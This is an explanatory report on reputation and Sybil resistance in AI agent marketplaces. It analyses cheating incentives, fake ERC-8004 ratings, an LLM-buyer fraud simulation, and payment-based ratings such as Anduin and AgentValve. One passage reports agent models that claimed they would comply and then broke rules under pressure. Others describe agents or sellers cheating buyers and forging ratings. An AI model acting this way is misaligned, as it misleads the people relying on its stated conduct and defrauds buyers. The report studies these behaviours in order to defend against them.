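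A cheating seller may also do better by keeping its old name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe a reputation by its score and the depth of the record behind it. If the newest review has a weight of 5%, a zero lowers a score of 0.95 only to 0.90, and the long record remains. They prove that cheating becomes more attractive as more of the seller's reputation survives it, if the value of each future reputation is held fixed.

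In their model, a better rating can also make cheating more tempting, because it brings in more business to exploit. Suppose an agent manages customers' money for a 1% fee and could steal half of what it handles in a day. It values tomorrow's profit at 95% of today's, and theft would cost it all its future fees plus a fixed penalty of $30. If it handles *v* dollars a day, stealing brings in 0.49*v* more than that day's fee but loses future fees worth 0.19*v*. Theft is therefore profitable once *v* exceeds $100. If the agent could steal only 15% of the money, it would gain 0.14*v*, and a larger business would make theft less profitable.

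### What newcomers pay for other people's cheating

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much cooperation is possible when changing names is free. In its model, players meet in random pairs. Two cooperating players earn 1 each, and two cheating players earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

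If names are permanent, players can punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. A cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer if new names are free. The players could instead all stop cooperating whenever anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation across the market.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, while established players sometimes cheat them. With α at 10% and very few mistakes, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses 0.05 on average in its first round, while an established player earns 1.06. The difference is 1.11, and a player has a 90% chance of staying for another round, so a player who starts again loses 1 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from cheating.

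The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 in this case, compared with 1 under permanent names. If 20% of players leave each round, the average falls to 0.89. Newcomers bear this loss, although nearly all of them are honest.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large market with occasional mistakes. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a new name unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Restricting newcomers to small jobs is less efficient because nobody receives what the newcomers lose. For agent markets, this suggests that new sellers should offer discounts rather than wait for work, since a discount at least benefits the buyer.

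An entry fee makes the dues explicit. It wastes nothing if all participants are alike, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players care only a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. With α at 10%, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the wealthy players, but a poor player expects to gain only 10 from its entire time in the market. Sellers of different sizes create the same problem, as they do for registration fees in auctions. A fee high enough to deter a large seller would exclude many small, honest ones.

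Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets it certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A cheater cannot get a second certificate, so buyers can trust a certified newcomer. In an agent market, the certificate would have to belong to the principal rather than the agent, because agents are software and easy to copy. As with ownership disclosure in auctions, certified entry would not be permissionless.

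### When the model changes but the name stays

Even a permanent name doesn't guarantee that the agent behind it stays the same, because a seller can replace its model and keep its rating. *Governable Individuals* (2026) describes this weakness of registered identifiers for agents that keep learning.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an operator moves an agent's instructions and memories to a different model. Three open models received the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They then made decisions in 12 regulated fields, mostly under pressure to break the rules. Over 5,760 runs, only some changes of model significantly altered how often the agent followed the rules. Before each test, every model said it would comply, so a buyer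 could not have detected the change by asking. The shared instructions and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and had little effect on the other two.

Like the quality scores in auctions, a rating based on a long history reacts slowly to such a change. Suppose a seller has 1,000 reviews, 98% of them positive, and switches to a model that satisfies only 60% of buyers. After 100 more reviews, its rating is still 94.5%. A rating based on the last ten reviews would react faster but also fluctuate more for honest sellers. A marketplace could give old reviews less weight when a seller announces a new model, but sellers would then have a reason to keep the change secret.

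An ERC-8004 identity is also a transferable token, so the name can change hands. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 identities were transferred within about two weeks of launch. Most of these transfers took place in the first day and a half, too early for the identities to have built up valuable reputations. Many may have been routine, since some platforms register identities in bulk and then hand them to users, as Xihan Xiong and co-authors report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* One account on the Base blockchain passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had received.

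### What the public ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating under ERC-8004 on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
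| Ratings without payment proof or a task record | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row is the study's measure of live agents. It counts any agent that lists a service, so the share that works may be lower.

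The standard lets reviewers attach a proof of payment but neither requires nor checks it. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent a USDC transfer of the kind x402 uses, though some may have paid from another wallet or tried a free service. Ratings with a proof attached were no more credible. The researchers flagged 92.6% of them on Base, the same share as among ratings without any evidence.

The scores are hard to compare because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100 under the same label, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if the registry capped scores at 100, one extra perfect score would raise the median agent's average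 to 90. Using the median score instead of the average would prevent this kind of manipulation until about half the ratings were false. The standard warns against averaging unfiltered ratings and leaves users to choose which reviewers to trust.

Manipulating an agent's score on Base therefore typically costs $0.0027. Among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. This ratio overstates the profit from manipulation, because the $0.70 is an agent's total income, not the amount a false rating would add. But a false rating pays for itself if it brings in just one extra one-cent sale that costs the seller little to fulfil.

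### How the shared-funder test works

ERC-8004 prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this rule by using a new wallet. To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues looked at where reviewers got their money:

1. For each reviewer's wallet, find the wallet that first sent it the currency used for network fees.
2. Trace the money back further, so that if A funded B and B funded C, all three belong to the same group.
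3. Combine groups on different blockchains if the same address started them.
4. Flag reviewers that share a source, leaving out sources that are smart contracts.

This test could flag honest users. A crypto exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary wallet, so two customers who later write reviews can have the same first funder. The study describes no step that excludes exchanges or similar services. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". The test can also miss real Sybils, such as when an operator funds its wallets from different exchanges.

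The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence of automation. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these wallets then stopped making transactions. The main test would not have linked them, because their money came through a contract.

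Liu's data also show that there are few reviewers. About ten weeks after launch, the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum had 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and one address had posted 65.8% of the ratings.

Automated ratings aren't always self-promotion. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, the median score among agents that still had ratings fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated nearly all the rated agents that lacked a registration file and so offered buyers nothing to choose. Some of these ratings may come from automated monitoring or tests, but they still tell a buyer little about whether customers were satisfied.

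Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a verified payment or task and limiting each funder's influence. A limit would do less harm than deleting every flagged rating, but customers of the same exchange would still share one limit. Another approach is to compute ratings from payment flows.

### Whether buyers use the ratings they see

Honest ratings help only if buyers pay attention to them. Karten and colleagues tested this in "The Lemon Market", a simulation of a used-car market with 12 seller identities, 12 buyers and 50 rounds. One fraudulent seller controlled zero, three, six or nine of the identities. It sold only cars in poor condition but advertised them as better. Each round, a buyer saw up to five listings with their prices, descriptions and ratings, and could buy one car.

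A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the rating of one of the fraudulent seller's identities fell below 0.3, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. The new identity therefore had a better rating than many of the identities buyers had already caught cheating, which is the opposite of treating newcomers worse until they build a good record.

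All sellers used Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, with three runs per condition. With three false identities, the fraudulent seller received less than 5% of revenue whichever model the buyers used. With nine, it received between 10% and 17%, and Claude and GPT buyers gave it more than Gemini buyers did. The buyers still avoided much of the fraud, since the nine identities made up three-quarters of the sellers. They also bought less, making about six bids per round instead of ten, though part of that fall may be because there were fewer honest sellers.

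Buyers could have done better by using the ratings consistently. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, while the false identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5. A simple program could have rejected every seller rated below 0.9, including the new false identities at 0.8. But honest sellers also started at 0.8, so if every buyer had followed this rule from the beginning, no seller could have earned a better rating. A workable rule would have to let some buyers risk buying from new sellers, perhaps at a discount.

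These ratings were also more reliable than those on ERC-8004, because only buyers who had bought a car could vote. The experiment doesn't show how buyers would cope if the fraudulent seller could also buy false ratings for a fraction of a cent.

Buyers did better when Karten and colleagues warned them that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and asked them to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to consider the seller's rating and their own past purchases. When the fraudulent seller used six false identities and the buyers were Gemini models, these instructions reduced that seller's share of revenue by about 30%, while the number of purchases stayed about the same. Buyers went from a large average loss to nearly breaking even.

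The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer, rewarding it for detecting fraud, getting good value and keeping the market active. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even though the number of false identities increased from three to about seven during training. The improvement was modest because the model was already good at detecting fraud. After training, its purchase rate for fraudulent listings was 11%. The fraudulent seller's model stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show whether the buyer could keep up with a seller that was also learning.

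## Ratings and payment limits backed by real spending

A false rating under ERC-8004 can cost a fraction of a cent because the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. Counting payments instead of reviews doesn't solve this problem, since a seller can pay itself from its own wallets and lose only the network fees. A payment is expensive to fake only if the money goes to somebody else. Some new systems for agent markets use this fact to rate sellers or limit what buyers can lose.

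### Why a rating needs a starting point

A rating is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between participants, so that renaming everyone changes nobody's score. Counting a seller's customers is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric rating can resist Sybil identities but that some asymmetric ones can.

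The proof starts with a seller S that ranks below another seller, T. S creates a false identity for every participant in the market, including T, and copies every link between them. The market now has two identical halves, and a symmetric rating gives matching participants the same score. The false T, which S owns, therefore scores as highly as the real T. A symmetric rating can prevent this only by giving everybody the same score, which gives buyers no information. Loiseau (2016) explains in *Network Economics* that the theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one identity.

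A buyer can tell the two halves apart because it knows which payments it made itself. If a rating counts only trust that reaches a seller through a chain starting at the buyer, every seller in the copied half scores zero. Such a rating is asymmetric because it treats the buyer differently from the other participants.

The aim of this approach is to limit what false identities gain, which *MeritRank* (2022) calls Sybil tolerance. It doesn't stop anyone from creating them. John Douceur showed in 2002 that preventing false identities without a central authority requires unrealistic assumptions, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

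### Maximum flow and minimum cuts

Suppose A and C are honest and B is not. Each link in the table has a capacity, the amount of trust it can carry.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| A to B | 10 |
| A to C | 15 |
| C to B | 10 |
| B to each of its false identities | 1,000 |

The maximum flow from A to B is the most trust that can travel between them without exceeding any link's capacity. Here it is 20, with 10 going directly and 10 through C.

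A cut is a set of links whose removal separates A from B. The two links into B form a cut with a capacity of 20, and no other cut is smaller. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. If the link from A to C could carry only 5, the two links leaving A would be the smallest cut and the maximum flow would fall to 15.

B can create thousands of identities and link them to itself with enormous capacities, but they all lie behind the same cut, so no more than 20 can reach any of them from A. To raise that limit, B has to persuade an honest participant to extend more trust.

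B might still improve its rank by lowering a rival's score. Suppose A trusts B with 2 and D with 1, and B trusts D with 2. D scores 3 and B scores 2, but if B withdraws its trust, D's score falls to 1. Loiseau's lectures therefore treat protecting scores and protecting ranks as separate standards. A rating based on maximum flow prevents Sybils from raising their owner's score but not its rank. B cannot withdraw its trust this way if the links are past payments on a blockchain, which nobody can delete.

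Post, Shah and Mislove applied maximum flow to online marketplaces in 2011. Their system, Bazaar, links participants through past successful purchases and treats a new purchase as risky if its price exceeds the flow between buyer and seller. Anduin adapts this idea to rank sellers, and AgentValve to limit payments.

### How Anduin turns payments into ratings

Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a graph of recent payments and needs no reviews or deposits. The graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other, and links each buyer to every provider it paid in the last 90 days. The capacity of a link is usually the amount the buyer spent.

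To rate an unfamiliar provider, Anduin starts with the providers the buyer already uses. It finds co-users, the other buyers that have paid those providers, and looks at where else they spend money. Suppose the buyer has spent $4 at provider P. Co-user X has spent $8 at P and $8 at a new provider N, and co-user Y has spent $1 at each. Anduin can rate N in three ways.

| Rating | How it treats the buyer's $4 at P | N's score |
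|---|---|---|
| Max-flow | X and Y share it | 4 |
| Sum | X and Y can each use all of it, so X adds 4 and Y adds 1 | 5 |
| Amplified | It doubles to $8 because two co-users paid N, and they share the $8 | 8 |

The max-flow rating often gives several providers the same score, because it can never exceed the buyer's own spending. It produced ties for 78% of the buyers in the researchers' test. The other two ratings loosen this limit so that wider use of a provider can raise its score.

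### Why a forged rating costs at least its own value

Suppose an attacker owns N and wants to raise its rating. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest co-user has paid N. (A payment from an honest co-user would be real business, not forgery.)

1. Every chain from the buyer to N must pass through a known provider and then through one of the attacker's wallets.
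2. A wallet becomes a co-user only by paying a known provider, and that money leaves the attacker's control. Call the total of these payments *m*.
3. The links between the known providers and the attacker's wallets form a cut with capacity *m*. The max-flow rating therefore can't exceed *m*.
4. The amplified rating enlarges only the links that leave the buyer, so the same cut still limits it to *m*.
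5. In the sum rating, each wallet adds at most what it paid the known providers, so the wallets together add at most *m*.

The result doesn't depend on how many wallets the attacker uses. The attacker can pay N from its own wallets at almost no cost, but those payments can't make up for a lack of spending at honest providers. To beat a score of 8 under the amplified rating, the attacker has to spend more than $8 at P. Under the max-flow rating, the attacker can tie with an honest rival that scores 4 but never beat it.

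The usual alternative is collaborative filtering, which here means counting the co-users that paid N. An honest rival with two co-users scores 2. An attacker could beat that score with three new wallets that each make a tiny payment to P and another to N. The six payments would cost about 10 cents in fees, using the researchers' figure of 1.7 cents for the average network fee.

### Accuracy and the price of first place

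The researchers tested the ratings on x402 payments from the 90 days before 21 June 2026. They tried to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay first in the following 30 days. Each buyer had 381 candidates on average. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list, or in its top 25.

| Rating | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
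|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' total spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating was about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. An attack would cost 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. The paper also reports an accuracy of 23.6%, but for a version that uses the logarithm of spending, whereas the $8,259 attack cost is for a version that adds network fees to spending. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the rating improves security at similar accuracy, but not that it improves both.

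The advantage over collaborative filtering is smaller against an attacker that only needs to rank near the top. Reaching the top 25 costs 11 times as much as it does under collaborative filtering. This smaller advantage matters if the buyer's agent compares several candidates before choosing.

Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used for most x402 payments. Circle would benefit if sellers needed a history of such payments to attract buyers. This doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the accuracy test.

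### When manipulation is still cheap

An attacker could target only the largest buyers. The largest buyer in the test had spent $12,612, and capturing first place on its list would cost $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The same attack would cost only $1.86 under collaborative filtering, but even at $291 it would be profitable if the attacker could defraud this buyer of more than that. Reaching the 79 largest buyers, which accounted for 91% of spending, would cost $5,490.

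The attacker's net cost may also be lower than these figures, because the attacker receives real services from honest providers and may be able to use or resell them. The figures also assume that the attacker pays the network fees, which x402 facilitators often cover. The fee-inclusive rating adds 1.7 cents to a link for each payment regardless of who pays the fee, so an attacker who pays only one cent could add 2.7 cents to a link. Using plain dollars would close this gap, and the amplified rating's accuracy would fall only to 22.5%.

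The assumption that known providers are honest matters more. Suppose a buyer once spent $1 at a provider that the attacker secretly owns. The attacker's wallets can pay that provider, and the attacker keeps the money. Under the sum and amplified ratings, each new wallet can add up to $1 to the score of another of the attacker's listings. The two network fees for this total about 3.4 cents. Only the max-flow rating still has a cap, equal to the buyer's total spending, and it is the least accurate of the three. An agent that tries many cheap services could easily have a dishonest provider in its history.

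Most buyers have little payment history. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days. Of those, 813 paid an unfamiliar provider that had at least two earlier customers. The accuracy figures cover only these 813 test buyers, or 0.6% of all buyers. A buyer with no past payments gets no ratings, and the researchers suggest that it start with a curated list. A new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it, which gives even an honest newcomer a reason to fake its first links.

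### Weighting payments by who makes them

TraceRank gives every service a single score, so a new buyer can use it immediately. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, treat each payment as an endorsement whose strength depends on the payer's reputation. The score of service *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + α · Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *r*ⱼ.

The starting score *s*ᵢ comes from outside information, such as a wallet's trading record. The weight *w*ⱼᵢ is payer *j*'s share of the payments to *i*, where recent payments count more and large ones count less than in proportion to their size. The constant α, between 0 and 1, reduces reputation each time it passes along a link.

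Shi and Joo give the example of a spam service that promises free tokens and collects $1 from each of 10,000 new wallets. A legitimate background-check service has 50 experienced customers that spend $5,000 in total. The spam service receives more payments and more money, but its payers have almost no reputation, so TraceRank puts the legitimate service first.

The formula guarantees that payers with zero reputation pass on no reputation. Shi and Joo argue that this makes TraceRank resistant to Sybil attacks, but they don't prove a minimum cost for an attack, and they leave experiments to future work.

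The formula also seems to allow some cheap attacks. Suppose α is 0.8 and a wallet with a score of 100 pays one cent to a spam service that has no other customers and no starting score. That wallet's share of the payments is 100%, so the service scores 80, the same as a service with 50 customers who each score 100. If the spam service then makes the only payment to each of ten other listings, each of them scores 64.

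An attacker can also dilute a rival's score. If the rival's only income is $100 from a reputable wallet, seven $1 payments from new wallets would roughly halve its score, because TraceRank reduces the weight of large payments. TraceRank's starting scores make it asymmetric, but asymmetry alone doesn't make a rating Sybil-proof. The choice of starting scores also matters, and Shi and Joo suggest ERC-8004 ratings as one possible source, although most of the reviewers behind those ratings look like Sybils.

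TraceRank and Anduin both let an attacker use the same trust more than once. Anduin's proof limits each listing's rating separately. An attacker whose wallets have paid honest providers can then use those wallets to pay any number of its own listings, for little more than the fees, and raise all their ratings at once.

In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, Seuken and Parkes (2014) describe a similar attack on systems for exchanging work. A participant that has earned trust claims that three new identities have each done 10 units of work for it. All three can then receive work based on the same original trust. They prove that some Sybil attacks of this kind are unavoidable if trusting a participant means fully trusting everyone it vouches for.

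### Trust that a payment uses up

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this reuse by reserving trust for each payment. After a buyer chooses a seller, a program on the blockchain checks whether enough unused trust connects the two, and blocks the payment if not. AgentValve doesn't rank sellers.

In the earlier graph, suppose A wants to pay B 12. AgentValve can reserve 10 on the direct link and 2 on the route through C, which leaves B and its false identities only 8 of the 20 units of trust leading into B. It then transfers the money, and A's feedback determines what happens to the reserved trust.

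| Feedback from the buyer | Reserved trust | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | The direct link from A to B grows by 12 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Negative | Disappears from every link on the route | None |

If B cheats and A complains, B and its identities can take at most another 8. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest buyers' possible losses at any moment, counting both unresolved and further payments, can't exceed the total capacity of links from honest participants to dishonest ones. This limit did not change in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities. The possible loss grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler rules that allowed larger payments to sellers with more positive feedback.

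The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not over time. If A doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the 12 units become available again and B can steal them again. A dishonest seller can also do good work first. If A is satisfied with the purchase for 12, the trust leading into B rises from 20 to 32, and B can exploit the larger amount later.

### Malicious complaints and new participants

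Dishonest buyers can use negative feedback to do damage, because each complaint destroys trust on every link along the route. AgentValve limits this damage in two ways. A dishonest buyer can gain a link into the honest part of the network only by paying an honest seller and giving positive feedback, and each route can have at most *H* links. For every unit of trust a complaint removes from the attacker's own link, it removes one unit from each of at most *H* − 1 links between honest participants. The total damage is therefore at most *H* − 1 times what the attacker has paid honest sellers.

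With a maximum of six links, $1 in payments can destroy at most $5 of trust. The attacker's real cost may be less than $1, because it gets some value from the services and a seller might refund the money without removing the link. A dishonest buyer can also pay and give no feedback, which ties up trust until the deadline, and then do it again.

New participants get their first links from TrustRoots, starting nodes that the system assumes are honest. A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives the same amount of trust from a TrustRoot, up to a preset budget. A $1 fee therefore allows at most $1 of purchases at a time until the seller earns more trust. An attacker that pays this fee and steals $1 breaks even if the victim complains, but it can profit if the victim misses the deadline for complaining. New buyers can make their first purchase through a TrustRoot without paying a fee.

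This gives newcomers a way to enter that Anduin lacks. Like Friedman and Resnick's "dues", it makes honest newcomers pay because others might commit fraud. Nobody has to approve each seller, but whoever launches the system chooses the TrustRoots. If any TrustRoot is dishonest, the proofs' assumptions no longer hold.

### What the limit costs buyers

On Ethereum, the simplest AgentValve payment, over a single direct link, costs $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees. That is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, and leaving feedback costs extra. The system therefore looks impractical for one-cent purchases unless it runs on a much cheaper blockchain or one approval covers many calls.

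The limit also blocks legitimate payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from six months of Ethereum transactions, and tested 100 payments on it. AgentValve allowed 41 of them when a payment could use up to four routes of six links each, and 50 with up to eight routes of ten links. No set of routes could have carried another 44, because the network had too little trust between the two parties. Longer routes allow more payments but also raise the maximum damage from complaints, from five to nine times the attacker's payments. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, AgentValve allowed every test payment under the looser setting.

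### Popular services that do bad work

Anduin makes a false ranking expensive and AgentValve limits how much buyers can lose at once, but neither guarantees good service. The seller that charges 1 cent per call could secretly save 0.6 cents on each by running a cheaper model. A buyer that doesn't notice keeps paying, and Anduin counts those payments in the seller's favor when other buyers choose. Under AgentValve, 100 calls with positive feedback would save the seller 60 cents and add $1 to the buyer's trust in it. Both proofs still hold, because the seller has forged nothing and the buyer has reported no loss.

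Anduin's accuracy test has the same limitation. It measures whether a rating predicts where buyers spend money next, so a rating that ranks a popular but bad service highly can score well. A payment also counts in full even if the buyer was disappointed and never came back. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues measured links by the number of days on which a buyer paid a provider, the amplified rating's accuracy rose to 25.5%. They argue that an attacker would have to wait a day for each extra unit of link strength, but the attacker could presumably use ten wallets for one day instead of one wallet for ten days. Each unit would then cost little more than a small payment and a fee.

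A buyer's agent could add some information about quality by spot-checking the work it buys. It could then remove any provider that failed a check from its list of known providers. That provider's other customers would no longer influence the ratings the agent uses, unless they had also bought from a provider still on the list.
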